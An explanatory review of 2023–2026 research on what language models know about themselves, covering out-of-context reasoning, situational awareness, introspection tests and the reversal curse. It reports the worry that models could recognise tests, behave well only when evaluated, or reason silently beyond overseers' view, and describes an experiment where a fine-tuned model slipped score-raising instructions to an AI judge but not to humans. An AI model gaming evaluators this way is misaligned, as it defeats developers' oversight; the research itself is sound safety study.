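# What language models know about themselves: from out-of-context reasoning to introspection experiments, 2023–2026

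## Three ways a language model could know something about itself

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make claims about themselves, including which company made them, how well they multiply, and whether they would take a gamble. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to find out when such claims are true and what makes them true. Part of the motive is practical, because if a model's account of its own tendencies were reliable, developers could ask it about the dangerous ones instead of testing for each one. But Binder, Chua and colleagues warned in *Looking Inward* (2024) that a model that knows a lot about itself might infer how its developers are evaluating it, and might exploit this to get around their oversight.

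"Knowing" here means little more than being able to give the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, Lindsey (2026) explicitly leaves aside whether AI systems have subjective experience, and readers can follow all of the experiments without a view on that.

### What goes on in a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is.

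Training changes the weights. In pretraining, developers run text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Much of the research on self-knowledge relies on fine-tuning because the experimenter decides exactly what the dataset includes and leaves out.

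A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. In-context learning is the use of facts and examples in the prompt, which influence the answer without changing the weights. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until someone grinds it. One system immediately answered "a sugar cube". Another wrote out reasoning about pencils, candles and coffee before it answered "a coffee bean". Each written step becomes part of the text that the network processes next, so an experimenter who wants to know what a model can do without a chain of thought has to forbid it.

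Activations are the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model computes at each layer while it processes text. They differ with every word, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. A forward pass is one run of the text through all the layers.

Two tools for altering models recur throughout this report. One is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that trains a small added matrix product and leaves the original weights fixed. Hu and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021) and reported that it could cut the number of values to train on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10,000.

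The other tool, a steering vector, is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour without training its weights. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) makes one by running the model on two contrasting prompts, recording the activations at the same layer, and subtracting one set from the other. It then multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds the result while the model processes new input. Lindsey made a vector for "all caps" in much this way, from a prompt in capital letters and a control prompt. Steering is unreliable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested vectors made from seven types of prompt. All seven types shifted behaviour in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied greatly between samples and was often in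 the opposite direction.

### One true answer, three possible sources

Suppose a language model usually chooses a 10% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $50, and takes the gamble in most similar bets. When a user asks about its attitude to money, it says that it takes risks. How did the model arrive at this true answer?

A language model may have read about itself in its training data. If the developer's documentation or a journalist's review contained the sentence "this model takes risks", for example, the model could simply repeat it. Many correct self-descriptions probably originate this way. Lindsey gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the standard type of network) because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture. Binder and colleagues treat "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" in the same way. The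 model still has to connect a description of some model with itself. That connection is self-locating knowledge, which is part of what researchers call situational awareness.

The training data may instead imply the description without stating it. For example, it might contain thousands of exchanges in which someone offers a choice between a safe and a risky option and the reply picks the risky one, with no word for risk anywhere. Betley and colleagues built a dataset of this kind in 2025, and the running example comes from them. A person who read through it could work out that the replies favor risk, and perhaps a model can too. This knowledge isn't private to the model, because anyone with the same records, including a different model, could in principle draw the same conclusion.

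Or the answer may draw on the model's internal state when it is asked. Whatever in the network produces the risky choices would then also shape the model's description of them. For instance, before writing anything, a model might compute which bet it would take and then how to describe that choice. This is roughly what researchers mean by introspection, but their definitions differ. Binder and colleagues define an introspective fact as one that nobody could derive from the training data alone. Lindsey requires that the internal state cause the description, so that a different state would have led to a correspondingly different description. This influence must not run through text the model has already produced. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) also requires the internal state to cause the description, but it lets the model reach that description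 by reasoning, even with the help of a tool.

The same true statement can be an implied description or an internal reading, depending on how the model was trained. Binder and colleagues give another example, "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If training included a lot of negative feedback on the model's multiplication, an outsider with the same data could reach the same conclusion, so the statement is probably not introspective. Without such feedback, it could be.

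Every answer a model gives comes from inside the network, so that alone does not show introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make this point in *Can LLMs Introspect?* using sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. A model uses its internal representations throughout this task, and nobody calls that introspection. For the risk-taking model, the question is whether its answer depends on the mechanism that picks the bets or on a separate self-description learned in training.

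### Why accuracy does not reveal the source

The obvious way to check a model's self-report is to compare it with the model's behaviour. If a model says it is risk-seeking, for example, researchers can have it place a few hundred bets and count the risky ones. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call agreement between report and behaviour faithfulness. They distinguish it from grounding, which requires that the description arise from the process it describes. Counting bets measures faithfulness but not grounding, because a model could pass whether it memorised the description, inferred it or read it from its own state.

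The three ways lead to different self-descriptions only when something changes. If the developer's documentation is out of date and later fine-tuning has made the model cautious, a model that merely repeats the documentation will still describe itself as risk-taking. A model that draws on its present state should describe itself as cautious. A model that infers its character from training data has evidence of both its earlier risky choices and its later cautious ones, and it is hard to predict which would influence its answer more.

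A model can also be right about itself by accident in other ways. Developers train AI assistants similarly, so a model that describes the typical assistant will often describe itself correctly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) guard against this by asking each question twice, once about the model itself and once about "capable AI agents in general". A model can infer the answer from the conversation too. If it has already placed five reckless bets, it can see the pattern in the text, as the user can. Finally, the wording of a question may help the model guess the right answer, which Singh and colleagues regard as a basic flaw in some existing tests.

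Training a model to report on itself more accurately does not remove the difficulty. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) rewarded models for correctly answering checkable questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a given edit to the prompt would change the final answer. The models improved overall, but Zeng and colleagues concluded that the gains did not consistently look like introspection.

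Humans are not a reliable standard for self-knowledge either. Singh and colleagues draw on psychological research, going back to Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which people sincerely gave explanations for their own behaviour that they had in effect made up.

Experimenters therefore try to block the sources one at a time. They can keep every description of the trait out of the fine-tuning data, so that the model can't simply repeat one. They can choose the trait at random, so that general knowledge about assistants doesn't help. They can give a second model the same behavioural records and see whether it predicts the first model equally well. Or they can change the model's activations directly with a steering vector. If a vector makes a model favour risky bets and the model's description of itself also shifts, nothing in the training data accounts for the shift, because no training took place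 in between.

Even then, a vector that stands for risk might simply make words about risk more likely. Lindsey illustrates the problem with the word "love". If researchers stimulate the part of a network that favours this word and ask the model what it is thinking about, it may well begin "I am thinking about" and continue with "love", without recognising its own state before completing the sentence. He instead asks whether the model notices anything unusual, which the word "love" would not answer. Singh and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a model could notice that something is odd without monitoring its own activations.

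### Out-of-context reasoning

Getting from thousands of risky choices to the statement "I take risks" requires reasoning. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning when neither the premises nor the steps appear in the prompt or the output.

Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI, who co-authored many of the experiments, explains the idea with a quiz question in his primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026). He asks a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and tells it to answer immediately. The model correctly replies "Camilo José Cela". Neither the prompt nor the reply mentions 1989, so the model presumably combined two separate facts, Swift's year of birth and that year's laureate, within its forward pass.

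Without the instruction to answer at once, the same model might write that Swift was born in 1989, that Cela won the prize in 1989, and that the answer is therefore Cela. The facts come from training in both cases, but here the model has already written the year by the time it needs it, so each step is a simple lookup. Evans classes this as in-context reasoning. In the slides for a 2023 talk, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, he gives a starker contrast in logical form. In one case, the prompt contains both "A implies B" and "A", and the model may write out its reasoning to reach B. In the other, the two premises appear only in separate training documents, the prompt asks whether B is true, and the model may not write out any steps.

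Out-of-context reasoning can also be inductive, meaning that the model infers a hidden fact from many training examples that each give partial evidence of it, then uses that fact on new tasks. The risky bets are an example of this. Evans suggests that some of the reasoning in such cases may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to store the data, rather than when the model is asked the question.

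Evans concedes that often nobody can be sure whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it. Researchers therefore look for examples that are very unlikely to appear ready-made in the training data, and he thinks the Taylor Swift question probably qualifies. It is a weaker example for models trained since March 2026, when he published the question with its answer. The same doubt applies to self-descriptions, since a model that says "I take risks" could have inferred this about itself or could be repeating text from its training data.

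Papers also use "out-of-context reasoning" differently. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, applies the term to reasoning from knowledge that a model acquired only in training, concentrates on logical relations, and trains only the representations of previously unseen tokens. Binder and colleagues distinguish out-of-context reasoning, whose conclusions follow from the training data, from introspection, whose conclusions do not. Under Evans's broader wording the two can overlap, because a model that silently works out what it would do and then reports some property of that behavior is also reasoning without visible steps.

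### The main experiments by date

- September 2023: Berglund and colleagues, in *Taken out of context* (2023), tested whether models act on descriptions of chatbots that they met only in training.
- June 2024: Treutlein and colleagues, in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models infer a hidden fact from scattered training examples.
- July 2024: Laine and colleagues, in *Me, Myself, and AI*, assembled a large set of tests of situational awareness.
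- October 2024: Binder and colleagues compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of it.
- January 2025: Betley and colleagues, in *Tell me about yourself*, asked fine-tuned models to describe the dispositions they had acquired.
- March 2025: Song and colleagues compared models' stated judgments about language with the probabilities those models assign to sentences.
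- May 2025: Plunkett and colleagues, in *Self-interpretability*, asked models to report randomly chosen preferences that fine-tuning had instilled.
- July 2025: Wang and colleagues, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), looked for what fine-tuning changes inside such models.
- August 2025: *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models can tell the temperature at which they wrote a sentence.
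- January 2026: Lindsey, in work that other researchers were already citing in 2025, added concepts to models' activations and asked whether the models noticed.
- May 2026: Singh and colleagues re-ran two kinds of introspection test with stricter controls.
- August 2026: Zeng and colleagues trained models to answer checkable questions about their own behaviour.
- September 2026: Blandfort and Pawar compared models' self-descriptions with their descriptions of AI agents in general.
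- September 2026: *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered models' internal states while the visible text stayed fixed.
- October 2026: Atkinson and colleagues looked inside fine-tuned models for signs that distinguish grounded self-reports from ungrounded ones.

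## 2023: Acting on facts read only in training

*Taken out of context*, which Lukas Berglund and seven colleagues published in September 2023, addresses the concern that a language model could pass a safety test without being safe. Developers test models before release, and researchers describe the tests in papers, code and social media posts, which later models may train on. A model that could recognise a test and remember what it had read might get a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, or by behaving well during the test and differently after release. The developers would have no sign that anything was wrong.

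Keeping the descriptions out of the training data might not be enough. In a talk in December 2023, Evans pointed out that a model with strong out-of-context reasoning might guess the missing information from the rest of the data.

### Situational awareness

The team called a model situationally aware if it meets three conditions. It knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, about as well as a human engineer does. It can recognise which of those stages it is in. And this knowledge is self-locating, meaning the model knows that the knowledge applies to itself.

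They explain the last condition with an example. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He now knows some facts about Brad Pitt but not that he is Brad Pitt. If the story mentions that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication for a serious illness, he won't look for the medication until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could know everything about how developers test models of its kind but not use that knowledge, because it has not connected it with the question it is answering.

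An appendix to *Taken out of context* restates the definition as conditions on behaviour. A model knows a proposition if it answers "Yes" whenever it is asked whether the proposition is true, however the question is worded. It has self-locating knowledge if, whenever its knowledge implies that a certain output would earn the most reward, it produces that output. The second condition is strict, since a model that worked out the best answer and deliberately gave another would fail it. The team did not claim that the formalisation was particularly good.

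Pretraining only teaches a model to predict text, most of which people wrote. The team speculated that a model might still learn that it is a model, because this knowledge could occasionally help with prediction. Suppose the developers delete any document that shares 2,000 tokens with another, and a paper describing this rule is in the training data. A model that understood the paper and recognised 1,999 tokens in a row from an earlier document could infer that the next token must differ from the one in that document. The team also suggested that a model might predict text by similar models more easily than text by humans, because it could use "a form of introspection on itself", but they tested neither idea.

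They tested out-of-context reasoning instead of situational awareness itself. In their version, a training document influences the model's answer to a prompt, even though only a reader who understands both would notice how they are related. They believed that models like GPT-3, before any training as assistants, had at most a weak form of situational awareness, and a test that every model fails doesn't help forecast when later models will pass. They wanted an ability that situational awareness probably requires and that improves gradually with model size, so that results from small models would reveal a trend. They ruled out chains of thought because an overseer could read the model's plan there and stop it.

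### Seven fictitious chatbots

The experiments use seven invented chatbots, each with its own task. The team fine-tuned models on descriptions of the chatbots, such as "The Pangolin AI answers in German", but never on examples of these seven doing their tasks. The team then told the model that Pangolin had received the input "What's the weather like?" and had it write Pangolin's reply. To succeed, the model had to answer in German, although the prompt was in English and did not mention German. The team asked 100 questions per chatbot and averaged accuracy over all seven.

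The prompt names the chatbot, so the model does not need the self-locating knowledge that it is Pangolin. In the amnesia example, the equivalent test is whether someone who has read about Brad Pitt's medication can say what Brad Pitt should do next.

Plain fine-tuning failed. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, scored at most 6%. It had scored 2% before fine-tuning, and the team attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

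They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 different ways, for instance "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". This raised accuracy to 17%. They also tried adding 50 worked examples for each of three further chatbots that were not in the test, so that the model could learn that descriptions predict behaviour. The examples were useless without the paraphrases, but with both, accuracy reached 37%. The average covers very different results for the seven tasks:

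| Chatbot | Task in the descriptions | Accuracy of GPT-3-175B, to the nearest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Reply to everything that it is helpful, harmless and honest | 100% |
| Raccoon | Give the opposite of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's international calling code | 60% |
| Narwhal | Judge whether a text is positive or negative | 10% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in a text | 10% |
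| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% |

Quokka's task only requires repeating a fixed phrase, and it accounts for roughly two fifths of the average. Pangolin, the standard illustration of the experiment, failed completely here. But the opposites and calling-code tasks are real successes, because the model had to pick the right task from its training and carry it out on new inputs.

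Average accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 5% to 42% across seven prompts. The 42% came from a format that the model had seen in the worked examples and that invites it to write down a thought before answering. For the prompts that did not invite this, including the one used for the table, the team read ten answers per task and found no written reasoning.

A harder version required models to combine two facts. For example, in some training documents the company Latent had released Pangolin, and in others Pangolin answered in German, but none connected Latent with German. The prompt then mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model, LLaMA-1 with 13 billion weights, averaged 9%. Scores on most tasks were near zero, but with one prompt the GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the questions. The team argued that only out-of-context reasoning could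 explain this, and it is hard to see why else a model would answer an English question about Latent's assistant in German. Oddly, the models replied in German here but not in the easier version, which used a different prompt, so for this task the phrasing seems to have mattered more than the number of facts to combine.

Larger models did better. With the paraphrases, the worked examples and the same prompt, the four GPT-3 models scored 10%, 14%, 29% and 37%, from smallest to largest. The trend held on a separate set of tasks that the team selected automatically from a public collection. The evidence for LLaMA-1 is weak, since the average scores across tasks for the models with 7 and 13 billion weights differ by only about one percentage point.

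Part of the GPT-3 trend arises because larger models are better at the tasks even when the description is in the prompt and they don't have to recall it from training. Between the two largest GPT-3 models, this in-context accuracy rose faster than out-of-context accuracy. Evans concluded in his December talk that out-of-context performance "does not improve very much with scale" after allowing for this, though he wanted more rigorous ways to measure it.

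The team also asked the models to state what a chatbot does instead of doing it. This was much easier, and given enough data, even the smallest models recalled the descriptions about as well as the largest. A model can therefore recall a correct description of a chatbot and still fail to act on it, so quizzing a model on facts about itself would not reveal whether it can use them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues tested the reverse, whether models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour.

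A last experiment, on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1, came closer to the original worry. The model wrote one-sentence film reviews as Pangolin and earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. The prompt did not mention German. After 500 training steps, models trained on descriptions of Pangolin used German 88% of the time, while models trained without them never discovered the bonus.

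In his talk, Evans reported a preliminary variant with a more realistic loophole. His group fine-tuned a Llama model on statements that a model can get a high score from an AI judge by slipping it an instruction to give one. The model then tried this in 4% of its film reviews, but never when the prompt said a human would judge them. Without the fine-tuning, it never tried the trick. The 4% rate was low, but the trick quickly became dominant once the group began training the model on the judge's scores.

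### Which sources a model believes

Real training data contains conflicting claims about any well-known model, some outdated or invented, so *Taken out of context* also tested whether a model learns which source to trust. Two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described 60 chatbots and disagreed about each one. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included an unsourced description that matched one of the two outlets. The team then asked GPT-3-175B about the other 20.

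The model sided with TechNews 98% of the time when TechNews had been right about all 40, 100% of the time when it had been right about 90% of them, and 92% of the time when it had been right about 75%. When both outlets had been right half the time, the model chose TechNews in 60% of cases. These tests measured only recall. The team also ran early tests of whether a model would act on the more reliable outlet's description, but the results were inconclusive.

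The term "out-of-context" comes from an earlier paper on the same question, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. One training document might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, and another might ask what xyz did and answer "Queen". Every definition began with one of two tags, both random strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the other never did.

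In a second stage of fine-tuning, the model saw new definitions with these tags but no questions. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about the new aliases, it answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the first stage must have changed how it learned from later text. The researchers call this effect implicit meta-learning. Within the Pythia family of models, the effect became noticeable at about a billion parameters, and they found a weak version even in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles.

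Learned trust in a source does not fully explain the results. When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a brand-new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. A simple classifier could not recover an alias's tag from the model's activations, which suggests that the model doesn't look up the tag when it answers. The researchers found some evidence for another explanation, that learning a reliably tagged definition changes the weights in much the same direction as changes that improve the related answers, but they did not claim that this explanation was complete.

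### Limits on what models take from a stated fact

While working on the chatbots, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland noticed that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this with invented celebrities. After fine-tuning on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", GPT-3-175B gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, it gave the right description for 50% of the names but never gave the right name for a description. Neither it nor the smaller GPT-3 models rated the right name as more likely than a random one. Models can easily reverse a sentence that is in the prompt. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%, though Berglund and colleagues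 treat this as tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. The failure depends at least partly on how developers train a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, got far better results on reversals by also training models on text with the word order reversed.

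The chatbot experiments gave the model descriptions with nothing to contradict them. *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) tested descriptions that conflicted with examples. Meinke and Evans fine-tuned a Llama-2 chat model on examples in which an assistant refuses every medical question, and added statements that it should give advice about certain body parts that the examples left out. The statements raised the natural logarithm of the odds of giving advice by only 0.58. Meinke and Evans compare this to a rise from 1% to 3%, but a shift of that size takes 1% only to about 1.8%. In another task, the examples showed mostly male teachers in European countries and mostly female ones in African countries, or the reverse, and statements claimed the opposite about particular countries. The statements affected models of every size, from 0.4 to 175 billion weights, and the effect grew surprisingly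 little with size (from 0.31 to 0.52). A weaker effect remained when the statements named only cities and the test named the country, so word association alone doesn't explain the result. If descriptions of the model itself work the same way, then what a model reads about its own character should affect its behaviour much less than what its training examples show it doing.

### The questions left open

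*Taken out of context* closes with a list of limitations, most of which double as proposals for new experiments.

- Could a model combine many more than two documents?
- Could it carry out a task that it had never met in pretraining? GPT-3 already knew German and calling codes, so the descriptions only had to point it to an existing skill.
- Why do paraphrases help, and which kinds? The team suspected that varying the order of the words matters, given the reversal curse. This can't be the whole answer, because a sentence like "The Pangolin AI answers in German" already puts the name first, as the test prompt does.
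- Do the results hold for realistic data? Mixing in ordinary web text, up to 80% of the total, reduced accuracy only modestly, but the descriptions were still far more concentrated than anything in pretraining.
- Can researchers test other components of situational awareness?
- If a model trains only on examples of good behaviour, could descriptions elsewhere in its training lead it to misbehave when the situation changes slightly?

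In 2024 Treutlein and colleagues had models infer a fact from many documents, and Laine and colleagues tested situational awareness more directly. Meinke and Evans had already begun to study the question about misbehaviour, but they found only weak effects. The behaviour they studied also appeared in the training examples, so they did not test whether a description can produce behaviour that the examples never showed.

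### Combining facts without written steps, after 2023

The 9% for combining two facts comes from models that are now several generations old. Other results from 2023 were not much better. Evans described a test by Allen-Zhu and Li in which GPT-4 had to say immediately which of two famous people was born first. It knew the birth years, but it was right only 71% of the time when they fell anywhere between 1900 and 1950, and barely better than chance when they fell within the same decade.

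As with inductive reasoning, a model might combine the facts while it answers or earlier, during training. Evans thought it very unlikely that a model could retrieve a hundred premises in a row without writing anything down, so success with such a long chain would suggest that the model had combined them during training. Meinke and Evans could not tell which explanation fit their results.

Models have since improved. In his 2026 reading list, Evans recommends starting with a set of 2025 posts by Ryan Greenblatt, which he calls a notable update on past work. Greenblatt reports that recent models can combine two and even three facts that they learned separately in pretraining, with no chain of thought, as in the question about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize. That is probably easier than the chatbot test, where both facts appeared only in a few thousand fine-tuning documents. So the posts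 show that GPT-3's difficulties were not a fixed limit of language models, but they don't establish how well a current model would do with Latent and Pangolin.

In 2025, Ye and colleagues studied how the ability develops by training small models from scratch on symbolic data. The models first memorised the answers, then generalised to new combinations of the kind they had trained on, and only later to combinations that differed from their training. Feng and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model can draw further conclusions from facts it learns in fine-tuning because of structures it acquired in pretraining. This might partly explain why fine-tuning on isolated facts only sometimes works.

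Models have become better at silent reasoning since 2023, which makes the safety worry more serious. If silent reasoning had stayed as weak as it was in GPT-3, overseers could have relied on reading what a model writes before it acts. Evans summed up that hope on a 2023 slide as "No knowledge without verbal reasoning!" Greenblatt also found that recent models can use filler text or repeated copies of a problem when they have to answer without a chain of thought. Overseers can't learn the steps behind the answer by reading the filler.

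## 2024: Inferring a hidden fact from scattered training examples

In the chatbot experiments of 2023, the training data stated every fact outright, often in hundreds of wordings. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) instead trained models on evidence for a fact without ever stating it. For example, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between a place called "City 50337" and known cities. The model could then often say that City 50337 was Paris.

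Their stated motive was to find out whether censoring training data works, not to study self-knowledge. Developers might try to stop a model from learning something dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen, by deleting it from the training data. The remaining documents could still contain hints, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols, and a model that pieced these together would know the fact anyway. In an August 2024 interview, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans compared this to a detective who reads thousands of redacted files and works out what the black bars cover. He added that deleting whole documents might make the inference much harder.

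Filtering of that kind has since become a serious proposal. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a series of rules and classifiers to remove documents related to biological threats from pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical knowledge and also suppressed it during pretraining. Their billion-weight model then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. This result measures how hard it is to restore the knowledge, but not whether a model can infer it from hints that the filter missed.

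### The setup

Treutlein and colleagues call the hidden fact a latent, z. One function, φ_T, generates the training documents from z, and another, φ_E, generates the test questions from it. If z is the identity of a city, φ_T might produce statements about distances and φ_E might produce questions about the local food. The test questions must differ in form from the training documents, and the prompt contains none of those documents. A model should be able to answer the questions well only if it has learned z.

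The team asked models for z directly in some questions, which it calls reflection questions, and never fine-tuned models on these. The score is the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, averaged over several fine-tuned copies. The models could not write out any reasoning first.

| Task | Hidden fact | Typical training document | Typical test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | What country is City 50337 in? |
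| Coins | Coin KLS lands heads 70% of the time | One flip of KLS came up heads | Is KLS more likely to land heads? |
| Functions | A function with a meaningless name divides by 3 and rounds down | For the input 19, the output is 6 | What is the function's definition? |
| Parity Learning | Which of eight variables are 1 and which are 0 | The sum of these four variables is odd | What is the value of this variable? |
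| Mixture of Functions | Outputs follow either x − 1 or 3x | Three inputs with their outputs | Which functions could have produced the outputs? |

### Locations: finding Paris from distances

A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney only places City 50337 somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance usually rules out one of them. Someone with a globe would therefore need a few documents to find the city.

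The team compared each unknown city with 500 known ones, all at least 2,000 km away, so that a model couldn't simply notice which cities were nearby. They added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, to avoid exact matches with figures from pretraining, and rounded the result. Other documents gave compass directions. The five unknown cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each had a random number for a name and about 5,000 documents.

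When asked "What city encodes to City 50337?" and the same question about the other four numbers, ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average, not counting refusals. The models could also use what they had inferred. Given the correct country's dish and four dishes from other countries in the same region, they put 57% of their probability on the correct dish, compared with 20% for guessing. To answer, a model has to get from the number to a country and from the country to its food without writing out the steps.

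A model might say "Paris" when asked about any unidentified city because Paris is famous. The untrained model is a poor check on this because it usually refuses to answer. The team instead swapped the names and measured how often the fine-tuned model said "Paris" regardless of which numbered city the question was about. A model that always says "Paris" would be right about City 50337 and wrong about the other four, averaging 20%, but its baseline would also be 20%, so it would get no credit. With five names and five answers, this baseline can't exceed 20%, well below the models' 56%.

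For the multiple-choice questions on cities, the team used the untrained model as the baseline. They found that it tends to pick the country in the middle of the others on the map. To keep this bias from producing correct answers, they centered the options on a country other than the correct answer. For Paris, the options were the countries closest to Belgium, which include France.

Two features of the experiment made the task easier. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the top of every training document and test question, described the model as working for a company that assigns numbers to real cities and as having access to their real names, so the model only had to work out which city each number stood for. The researchers also deliberately chose famous cities. When they tried Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities.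 It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. What a model learned in pretraining can thus override the evidence in its fine-tuning data. The same might happen with facts about the model itself, if pretraining has taught it that AI assistants are cautious and the fine-tuning data shows it taking risks.

### Coins: combining more than a hundred documents

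A person could solve the Locations task with three or four well-chosen documents. The Coins task requires far more, because a single flip is very weak evidence of whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Someone who guesses 80% after seeing heads and 70% after seeing tails would be right only 55% of the time.

How many flips would it take to be right 90% of the time? If a coin lands heads with probability p, the share of heads in n flips has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). That is about 0.458/√n for the 70% coin and 0.4/√n for the 80% coin. In a normal distribution, 10% of results lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and another 10% lie that far below it. A dividing line between the coins should therefore be 1.28 standard deviations above 0.7 and 1.28 below 0.8. This requires

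0.1 = 1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4) / √n,

which gives √n ≈ 11 and n ≈ 121. Treutlein and colleagues calculated the error rates from the binomial distribution instead of this approximation and got 122 flips, or 200 for 95% confidence.

The training data described four coins with neutral names such as KLS. There were 1,500 documents for each coin, and each document contained one flip. Two coins were fair, one was biased towards heads, and one was equally biased towards tails. The biased coins landed on their more likely side 70% of the time for half of the models and 80% of the time for the other half.

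The team then asked whether, in 100 flips, KLS was more likely to have landed heads 70 times or 80 times. All the models gave 80 a higher probability, including those trained on the 70% coin. But the models trained on the 80% coin favored it more strongly, and the team used this difference to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. So fine-tuning does combine weak evidence from many documents, but here it shifted the probabilities too little to correct the 70% models, which would still have given a user the wrong answer.

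The models also overestimated the coins' biases when they predicted individual flips. They gave the favoured side of the 70% coin a probability of about 82%, and that of the 80% coin about 97%. The team didn't know why, but suggested that OpenAI's chat-model training or its fine-tuning service might be the cause.

This makes the wrong answers harder to interpret. A model that predicts heads 82% of the time and reports a bias of 80% is wrong about the data but nearly right about its own predictions. The team rescored the answers against the biases the models had learned. Multiple-choice scores stayed the same, but scores on open-ended questions got worse for GPT-3.5 and better for GPT-4. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the models were reporting the coin's bias or their own behaviour.

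GPT-3.5 beat its baseline at identifying which side a coin favoured, but it could not distinguish biased coins from fair ones. GPT-4 did both well.

### Functions and Parity Learning

In the Functions task, GPT-3.5 learned 19 simple functions at once, each with a random six-letter name. Each basic training document gave one input between −99 and 98 and the function's output. GPT-3.5 could then write correct Python definitions for most of the simpler functions, but it struggled with combinations such as 3x + 2.

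The results varied, and nobody could explain why. The model gave the right definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but almost never defined x + 5 correctly, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. It had apparently learned that the function added a small number, but not which one. Some random names also seemed to cause errors. When a name began with "py", the model sometimes replied with the kind of text that Python prints to refer to a function in memory.

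The models could also work backwards from an output to a possible input, though they had only seen inputs followed by outputs. This seems to conflict with the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned in pretraining to invert simple functions, whereas nothing in pretraining would help them get from an invented composer's works to his name. Combining two functions was much harder. To get any result, the team had to train the model on combinations drawn from eight of the functions and then test it on the others. Even so, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20 points when adding or subtracting outputs.

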